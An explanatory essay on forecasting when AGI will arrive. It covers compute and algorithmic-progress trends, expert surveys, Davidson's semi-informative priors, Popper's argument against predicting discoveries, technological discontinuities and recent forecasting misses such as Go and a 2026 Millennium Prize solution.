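# Forecasting when general AI software will arrive: algorithmic progress and the number of projects

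## What is being forecast, and why software is the uncertain part

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Governments, investors and AI companies now plan around forecasts of its arrival, and those forecasts differ by decades. The arrival date is the day the first project reaches the stated milestone. A project is a group trying to build AGI with its own staff, computing power and research direction, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as two projects.

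Every project relies mainly on computing power and algorithms. Computing power, or "compute", is the number of calculations a project's machines can do. Algorithms are the procedures those machines follow, which in AI include the design of a model, the way it learns from data and the methods for using it afterwards. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computing power, or better performance from the same amount. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a new standard for recognising objects in photographs. The computation needed to match its performance has since fallen about threefold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026).

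Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows to about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

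The software factor is the least certain of the three. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. If the factor is 60 rather than 3, effective compute grows 225-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes about fifteen months instead of nearly three years.

Efficiency is the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so even perfect measurements cannot cover a level that no system has reached. AGI may need a breakthrough, meaning a new idea without which no project could reach some capability at any affordable scale. If it does, the breakthrough will not appear in the efficiency figures until someone has the idea.

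### A forecast is a spread of dates

A full forecast of when general AI software will arrive is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each future year and for "never". Naming a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, and the tail is the probability of arrival far beyond that date.

A hazard rate, written *h*, is often a helpful starting point for building the distribution. It is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *h* is a constant 5%, the chance of no AGI in the first year is 95%, and the chance of none in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So the chance of arrival within ten years is about 40%. This is less than ten times 5%, or 50%, because each year's 5% applies only to the cases where AGI has not already arrived. The median is about thirteen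 and a half years, the average wait is twenty, and the chance of no AGI after thirty years is 21%.

If the hazard instead starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point every year, as it might if projects were getting steadily closer to AGI, the median barely changes, to just over eleven years. But the chance of still having no AGI after twenty years is about 10%, compared with 36% at the constant rate. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for a long wait, and they would miss it if they compared only the medians.

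A published median can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Summarizing this as "experts say 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree by 2100. If the medians are treated as one person's forecast and that 20% is included, the chance by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057.

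### The milestone moves the date

In the same weeks, the same panel gave a median forecast of 2030 for a narrower milestone, an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The panel's definition of AGI was more demanding. It required a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The two medians are twenty years apart because the panel was asked about different milestones.

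Small changes in wording can have a larger effect than that. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. Yet an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close.

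Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by its authors, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

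Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists and when it affects the economy. A capability may first exist inside the company that developed it, then spread into products, and only later show up in productivity or employment. The arrival date refers only to the first of these stages. In American factories, sector-wide gains from electric power came two to four decades after the first adoption. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

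Definitions also differ in the level of performance they require and the range of human work they cover. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is well below the level of skilled professionals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a very high bar in a single line of work. Its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought this would probably arrive in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown. The expert panel's forecast of 2050 is 23 years later. Some of that gap surely reflects disagreement, but the two groups were forecasting different events and made their forecasts half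 a year apart.

### The hardware argument

Before anyone could extrapolate the abilities of AI systems, there was one trend that looked solid enough to carry a date: the falling price of computation. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the argument that several well-known researchers had built on it:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within several decades.
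2. Once it is cheap, someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did much of the work on the first premise. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, which detects edges and motion. Robot-vision programs could already imitate this, and doing it at the retina's speed took about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected machines of that power to be cheap in the 2020s.

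Even a large error in the estimate would change the forecast by relatively few years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compares Moravec's figure, equal to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, with an upper bound of 10<sup>17</sup> based on a count of neurons, synapses and signals. With computer speed doubling every twelve to eighteen months, this thousandfold difference adds only ten to fifteen years. The leading supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Reaching these speeds on cheap machines was a further, less certain step. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), as revised in May 2020, gives only a 30% chance that hardware had already matched the brain at a similar running cost.

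The second premise concerns software, and Moravec argued for it too. He answered sceptics who pointed to decades of disappointing AI by arguing that AI programs had been stuck at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold. He put this down to shrinking funding that more groups had to share. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. On this account, the field had been short of hardware all along, and good software would follow faster machines. Bostrom added that the software might come from copying the brain, which perhaps learns by only two or three basic rules that neuroscience was close to identifying.

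Neither of them had a good reason for any particular delay between the hardware and the software. Shulman and Sandberg's paper gives the argument's delay as two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their conference talk, Sandberg gives it as thirty years. The date in the conclusion is only as reliable as that number. Grace (2015) describes how far off it could be in either direction. Perhaps the brain runs on easy algorithmic ideas, and somebody with enough hardware gets human-level AI almost at once. Or perhaps it relies on important algorithms we don't know, and replacing them with brute force would take an unimaginable amount of hardware. Most possibilities lie in between.

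### When software is the limit

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that software was the biggest bottleneck. Nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, he argued, so extrapolating from hardware was a poor way to predict dates. One such prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's in 1996, which relied on hardware trends to forecast a singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, by 2021. Yudkowsky had dropped the prediction long before 2021.

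Shulman and Sandberg made the same objection in more detail. Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better hardware did help in chess, computer vision and text processing, but software improvements often brought the bigger jumps. AI might therefore depend on algorithmic inventions that are very rare and have to come in sequence, since each experiment takes time and the next one depends on its result. If so, ten thousand people working for one year probably could not match a thousand people working for ten, and progress would be slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable.

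The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If Moravec was right that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, they got almost none of the growth before 1990, so whether more hardware brings intelligence had hardly been tested by then. Progress since 2010 also doesn't fit very well with the view that advances depend on rare inventions. Genewein and colleagues call the scaling of models and data the main driver of the past decade's progress, with the computation in the largest training runs growing about fourfold a year. They attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, with only a few breakthroughs. Software still mattered, since by their figures algorithms have improved about twice as fast as chips.

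Hardware and software may also not be separate inputs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many algorithmic improvements pay off mainly at large scale. Developers with the most computing power have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while smaller developers have seen gains much closer to those from hardware. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. The sequence in the hardware argument, with machines first and software some decades later, would then be the wrong way to model the problem.

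Shulman and Sandberg's more surprising conclusion was that the later the software arrives, the more spare hardware there will be to run it. If it comes early, when hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI needs about the biggest computer its makers can afford. That leaves little to run more copies, and further growth has to wait for better chips. If the missing ideas take decades longer, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, and there is far more of it than the finished software needs, a surplus known as a hardware overhang. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the money that would have run one copy runs about 58 after a ten-year delay and more than 3,000 after twenty years. Salamon (2011) made the related point that if software is the bottleneck, the available hardware may let AI think much faster than people do.

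So someone optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a change that was both late and smooth. The late dates in a long-tailed distribution are not always reassuring, because in some of those cases the decisive idea comes after years of disappointment, when few people are still preparing for it.

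This argument is stronger for late arrival than for early arrival. The early case assumes that building the first AGI takes about as much hardware as running it. But Moravec had already expected that a factory supercomputer, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would do the training, and that each robot would then run a copy of the result. A project with such a machine could run about a thousand copies on it the day after training finished, however scarce hardware had been until then, so early arrival could also be abrupt.

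Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of computing power fairly tractable to forecast, but its effect on AI capabilities much less so. If AGI turns out to need a different approach from today's, they regard forecasts beyond that shift as nearly uninformative. A forecaster who still wants a date has to estimate how much progress is needed, how fast researchers are making it, and how many projects are pursuing it. The progress needed could be one breakthrough, several, or only more of the current steady improvement.

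## Estimating the chance from past failures

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and none has succeeded. A forecaster can use this record without knowing which algorithms are missing. Seventy years of failure should lower the estimated chance of success in the next ten years, but how much depends on what it was reasonable to expect in 1956.

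### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by trials gives 100% even after only three sunrises, which is overconfident. For AGI, the same division gives a chance of zero because no attempt has succeeded yet, however short the search has been.

Laplace assumed instead that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Each result makes some values more plausible and others less. Averaging over them gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

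If each year from 1956 to 2025 is a failed trial, there are 70 failures and the chance of arrival in 2026 is 1/72. The chance of failing every year from 2026 to 2036 is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 81/82. The terms in between cancel, leaving 71/82, so the chance of arrival in those eleven years is 11/82, or 13.4%.

That is too high, because the rule's starting estimate is absurd. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. The rule lowers its estimate only after failures, but people already knew that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The first trial gets a 50% chance whatever its length, so the chance for the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

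### A lower starting chance

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but turned its hidden assumptions into explicit choices. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and this one is "semi-informative" because it draws on a little background knowledge. The forecaster chooses four things:

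- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to *f* as failures mount up. Laplace's value is 1.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year or some amount of effort.

The formula follows from imagining *v* successes in *v*/*f* trials before the start date, so that the fraction of successes is *f*. After *n* real failures the fraction is *v*/(*v*/*f* + *n*). Dividing top and bottom by *v* gives the chance for the next trial:

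1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

The term 1/*f* is the difficulty the forecaster expected at first, and *n*/*v* is the extra difficulty inferred from failure. The true chance *p* is constant in this model. But a long run of failures is more likely if *p* is low, so the forecaster's hazard rate falls with each year without AGI.

Two people who agree on *f* can still update very differently on the same failures if they choose different values of *v*. Suppose both start at 1/100 and see 50 failures. The estimate falls to 1/600 with *v* = 0.1, to 1/150 with *v* = 1, and only to 1/105 with *v* = 10. Davidson finds the first and last of these reactions unreasonable and prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

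Davidson's central choice is *f* = 1/300 with *v* = 1. After 70 failed years, the chance for 2026 is 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370. The chance of failing every year from 2026 to 2036 is 369/380, which leaves a 2.9% chance of arrival, less than a quarter of Laplace's figure. With *v* = 0.5, the chance of arrival would be 2.4%.

If a forecaster started with a yearly chance of 1/300, seventy years of failure have only cut it to 1/370. Someone who expected the job to take centuries has learned little from the first seventy years. The long record of failure is therefore a weak argument for a very low chance, and anyone who gives AGI well under 1% by 2036 must have started out very pessimistic. The same record lowers an optimist's estimate much more, from 1/10 to 1/80.

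The start date changes the estimate only modestly. Counting only from 2000, when a billion dollars first bought roughly the processing power of a human brain, raises the estimate from 2.9% to 3.3%. One could also start in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. That adds thousands of failures, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson weights the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress. This reduces them to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years and gives a chance of about 2% for 2026 to 2036.

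### Where the starting chance comes from

The answer therefore depends mostly on *f*. Davidson chose it by looking at reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years; a cautious reading gives AGI a 25% chance in its first 100 years | About 1/300, with 1/3000 and 1/50 as extremes |
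| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | If there are ten, fewer than 0.5 should arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Each open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in a given year | About 1/170 |

Davidson rightly calls all four arguments fairly weak. The list of successful technologies leaves out the fields that failed, so the cautious reading is much lower than a 75-year median would suggest. The conjectures provide the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson's preferred range for *f* is 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the chance of AGI from 2026 to 2036 between 1.0% and 6.1%.

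Reviewers of the report suggested comparing general AI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would push *f* towards zero. I would give that reference class little weight, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible and there is no similar evidence for teleportation. This weighting is a judgement, since no formula determines which similarities matter most.

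The classes are also too broad to distinguish between similar milestones. A forecaster could put a somewhat easier or harder version of AGI in all the same classes and get the same date. Davidson's milestone is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Requiring the software to match only the median worker should bring the date forward, but the table doesn't show by how much.

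### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because the world put far more effort into AI in 2025 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years worked so far.

Giving each researcher-year the same chance is simpler but has odd consequences. If the field grows exponentially, most of the probability falls within a few decades. And after a thousand years of growing effort without success, the forecaster would be as hopeful about the next year as ever.

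The percentage version follows from a standard economic model of research, in which technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes new progress easier and negative if past progress makes it harder. Twentieth-century research suggests that φ is below 1, since the number of researchers grew exponentially while the pace of improvement stayed roughly constant. In that case *A* is proportional to *R*<sup>1/(1−φ)</sup>, where *R* is the total researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in *R* then brings the same percentage improvement in technology. If each such improvement is equally likely to produce AGI, then so is each 1% increase in *R*.

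To connect this with *f*, Davidson treats the growth of the American research workforce, which averaged 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, as normal. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary years.

A trial can also be defined as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition to convert between computation and research. Over seven years, the computation needed for a fixed score had halved about 5.5 times, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled. One doubling of research is therefore equivalent to about five doublings of computation. At that rate, the growth from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, equals about 193 ordinary years. If the largest runs have since grown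 fourfold a year, the pace Genewein and colleagues report, each year adds another 6.6.

The table extends these inputs to 2026, with *f* = 1/300 per ordinary year and *v* = 1, on the assumption that research and computation keep growing at the same rates until 2036.

| Definition of a trial | Ordinary years of failure by the end of 2025 | Ordinary years of effort, 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI, 2026–2036 |
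|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 70 | 11 | 2.9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 175 | 27.5 | 5.5% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 226 | 72 | 12% |

Faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts, which limits how much it raises the chance. If a field had always grown at one steady rate, however fast, the chance for these eleven years could not exceed 11/81, or about 14%. The chance could exceed that only if growth accelerated. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each further year would add a smaller percentage to the total and so add less to the chance. More projects raise these estimates only by adding researchers and computing power.

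The 12% estimate assumes the largest training run will be about four million times bigger by 2036. If computation only doubles each year, the chance is 6.5%. But growth has already been faster than in Davidson's cautious low scenario from 2021, in which the largest run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. At fourfold growth a year, that increase takes less than six years.

### The overall estimate

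Davidson's central estimates of the chance that AGI arrives from 2021 through 2036 are 4% when trials are measured in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computation. The computation figure also draws on estimates of the computation in a human childhood and in all of animal evolution. Davidson gave each type of trial a 30% weight and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020.

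The result is an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic assumptions throughout lower the 2036 figure to 1%, while optimistic ones, including a later start date and a $100 billion training run, raise it to 18%. Davidson also calculated that the central 2036 figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Much of that fall is because eleven years would remain instead of sixteen.

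These numbers are less exact than they look because the reference classes and the upward adjustments for effort rest largely on judgement. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the method by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, identifies these as the method's most important parts.

### Does a constant chance make sense?

Research is cumulative, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957 with the computers and ideas of the time. But when each calendar year counts as one trial, the model assigns the highest probability of success to the first year of the search.

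Davidson tested how much this matters by splitting AGI into several independent parts, all necessary, and applying the same formula to each. The chance of finishing within the first hundred years stays at about 25%, but the yearly chance starts close to zero, climbs, and exceeds the simple model's after 25 to 50 years. For 2021 to 2036, the calendar-year estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred. Assuming that researchers must complete the parts in order has a similar but stronger effect.

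So the unrealistic assumption seems to make the estimate slightly too low, if anything. But this test assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are finished. Someone who believed in 2020 that several hard and unrelated problems were still unsolved should have given an estimate below 4.2%. Holding the hundred-year chance at 25% also means relying again on the judgement about reference classes.

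### Updating on visible progress

The method deliberately ignores how much progress AI has made toward AGI, and this is its most serious omission. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and whether AGI exists yet. That person would count 2025 as a failure, just like 1975. Similarly, someone who heard each year only whether a bridge had opened would grow more pessimistic even as the builders neared the far bank.

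Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of the method. In 2021 the method seemed to overstate the near-term chances, because the best systems were so far from AGI. It can be defended as a starting point, since a forecaster who begins at 5% can then adjust that figure up or down based on the remaining evidence. Where progress towards a goal can be measured, Davidson considers extrapolating from that progress more practical.

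Epoch AI's staff compared forecasting models in 2022 and rated Davidson's model the best of those based on broad historical patterns. But they gave it a weight of only 0.28, compared with 0.50 for a model that estimated how much computation AGI would need and when developers could afford it. The computation model's median date for AGI was 2052, while Davidson's was after 2100. Epoch AI attributed the difference mainly to the long tails of the historical models, which probably correspond to futures where AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

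With Bayes' rule, we can calculate how strong the other evidence must be to raise the chance of AGI by 2036 to 50%. The new odds equal the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. A 2.9% chance is odds of about 1 to 34, so the evidence would have to be about 34 times more likely. Starting from the 12% in the computation row, it would have to be about 7 times more likely.

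The passing of time provides almost no evidence. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year chance for 2027 is 1/371 instead of 1/370. The growth of computing power is stronger evidence, but the 12% already includes it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that could change the estimate substantially is about what AI systems can do, such as whether they complete long professional tasks unaided and how quickly those tasks are getting longer.

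I don't know how to calculate the ratio for such evidence. It should be well above 1, since we would expect AI to do long stretches of skilled work a decade before AGI and would be more surprised to see this if AGI were centuries away. But impressive results have misled people before, and more than a decade has passed since AlexNet without AGI. A ratio of 3 would raise a 2.9% chance to 8% and a 12% chance to 29%. A ratio of 10 would raise them to 23% and 58%.

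For 2026 to 2050, the calendar-year method gives a 6% chance and the researcher-year method gives 12%. As a rough comparison, forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in April and May 2026 imply a 40% chance by 2050. To reach 40%, an expert who started from 6% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, and one who started from 12% would need a ratio of about 5.

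## Why a single breakthrough is hard to date

If AGI requires only one more idea, its arrival date depends mostly on when somebody has that idea. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict this.

### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that laws or trends in past history let us predict its future course. Karl Marx's forecast that socialism would replace capitalism was a leading example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core has two premises and a conclusion:

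1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is decisive. To predict a discovery in full, a forecaster would have to describe what the discoverer will find, and anyone who can do that has already made the discovery. For example, someone who could write out the missing algorithm for AGI today could also run it today. McDonough illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the trends in population and food supply but could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

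Popper accepted that some predictions about society are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produced them. A forecaster who extends a trend therefore assumes that those conditions will last.

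Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, nobody knows it yet, but people may still be able to say something about it. Early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build one. Estimating a date requires even less knowledge. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

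This reply refutes the claim that nothing can be said about timing. But an insurer's errors largely cancel out because it has thousands of customers, while someone forecasting a single breakthrough has nothing to average over.

### How long mathematical problems stay open

Mathematics has unusually good records of how long ideas take to arrive. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. They usually know when it was proposed and, if it has been settled, when that happened. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The researchers estimated the fraction still open after any number of years, counting unsolved conjectures for as long as they have been open. The fraction follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

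An exponential curve means a constant hazard rate, here ln 2/117, which gives Davidson's figure of about 1 in 170 per year. Even if that rate is exactly right, the 90% range for how long a newly posed conjecture will stay open runs from about nine years to 505, with a 5% chance of falling below it and a 5% chance of falling above it. More data about other conjectures would not narrow that range.

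The rate is uncertain too. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures if someone solved them, which would make the wait look too short. Especially hard problems may become more famous, which would make the wait look too long. The curve also groups conjectures by age, so it averages over very different amounts of effort, from a few people working centuries ago to large university departments.

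### No fire alarm

A constant hazard also means that the wait gives no sign of ending. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that major inventions look roughly like this even to the people who make them. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that nuclear power would take fifty years, but says he has lost the citation.

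People judge how far off an invention is by whether they can see how to do it. Not seeing how feels the same fifty years before the invention as two years before. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the 1 comes up.

The date also depends on what the leading group knows, and most experts are not in that group. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it, but nearly everyone outside the project would still have thought it was decades away.

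The "fire alarm" refers to an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley ran in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, whereas students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that people in groups fear looking foolish, and that an alarm works because it makes reacting socially acceptable. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm because people will be able to explain away every sign that comes before it.

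Yudkowsky clearly chose flight and nuclear energy because they were surprising. Insiders who expected too much are just as easy to find. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* cites a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took forty.

The two cases show that leading experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens. Suppose experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when an invention is decades away, and 60% of the time when it is two years away. Hearing them say it should then reduce the odds that the invention is two years away, rather than decades away, to two-thirds of what they were. Their forecast would be weak evidence of a long wait, but two selected cases aren't enough to estimate the real percentages. Yudkowsky claims only that confident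 forecasts of a long wait deserve little trust, not that "fifty years" usually means two. The objection that the cases were selected does not weaken this narrower claim much.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined a broader sample of 38 technological trends. It found ten events that each added more progress at once than the previous trend would have added in a century. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and the average rate was about one per trend per thousand years (Grace 2020). The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a typical trend probably has fewer.

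Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth an enormous effort.

The first powered flight, Yudkowsky's other example, is not on the list. The Wrights' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour and covered only hundreds of feet. The jump came in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic without stopping, about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they could not break the record for crossing the ocean until one of them had the range. An invention can therefore surprise its inventors without causing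 a jump in performance. Steady progress can also produce a jump when people track a measure that it does not affect until later.

Some jumps may be predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling very fast. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to be much faster than every aircraft. Grace thinks someone who had compared the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could plausibly have forecast this.

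High-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, would have been much harder to forecast. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. The next year, another superconducted at over 90 degrees, and by 1988 the record was about 125. In the study, sharp changes in the rate of progress nearly always came with a jump, so one jump is a reason to expect more soon.

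The study included two trends in AI, chess performance and image recognition, and neither had a large jump. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is generally smooth. Progress that looks smooth when averaged over many small gains can also include a single idea that nobody expected.

The dates of these advances also depended on how hard people tried. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858, and the next working cable came eight years later. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, since the public had lost confidence and the businessman Cyrus Field had to raise the money again.

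### The Go forecast

In May 2014, the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked experts when a computer would beat the best human players at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. AI researchers tended to say "maybe ten years", professional players expected about twenty, and some people thought it would never happen. Less than two years later, AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

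This was a smaller forecasting failure than it sounds. If "maybe ten years" meant a 50% chance within ten years at a constant hazard, it implied a 12% chance, or about one in eight, of it happening within the 22 months it took.

The ten-year forecast for Go was wrong because DeepMind had both new methods and Google's computers. Transpolitica reports hearing that some of the forecasters later said they had never expected one organisation to devote such vast resources to the problem. This is hearsay, but it makes sense. In Popper's terms, the forecast was conditional on people continuing to work on Go roughly as they had before, and they didn't.

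Even after AlphaGo succeeded, nobody could say for certain what it meant for AGI. When IBM's Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, observers learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously than Deep Blue because he saw its method as more general, but he accepted that others could reasonably call it another narrow success.

### Mathematics in 2026

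The largest recent test of such forecasts comes from mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer was about 2054.

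OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems on 8 September 2026. The problem was whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model showed that such a flow can stop being smooth, or "blow up". The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The solution came less than two years after the survey, whose median forecast was about 28 years too late.

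Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had given only a 7% chance of this by December 2027, partly because Todd expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. Todd had also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

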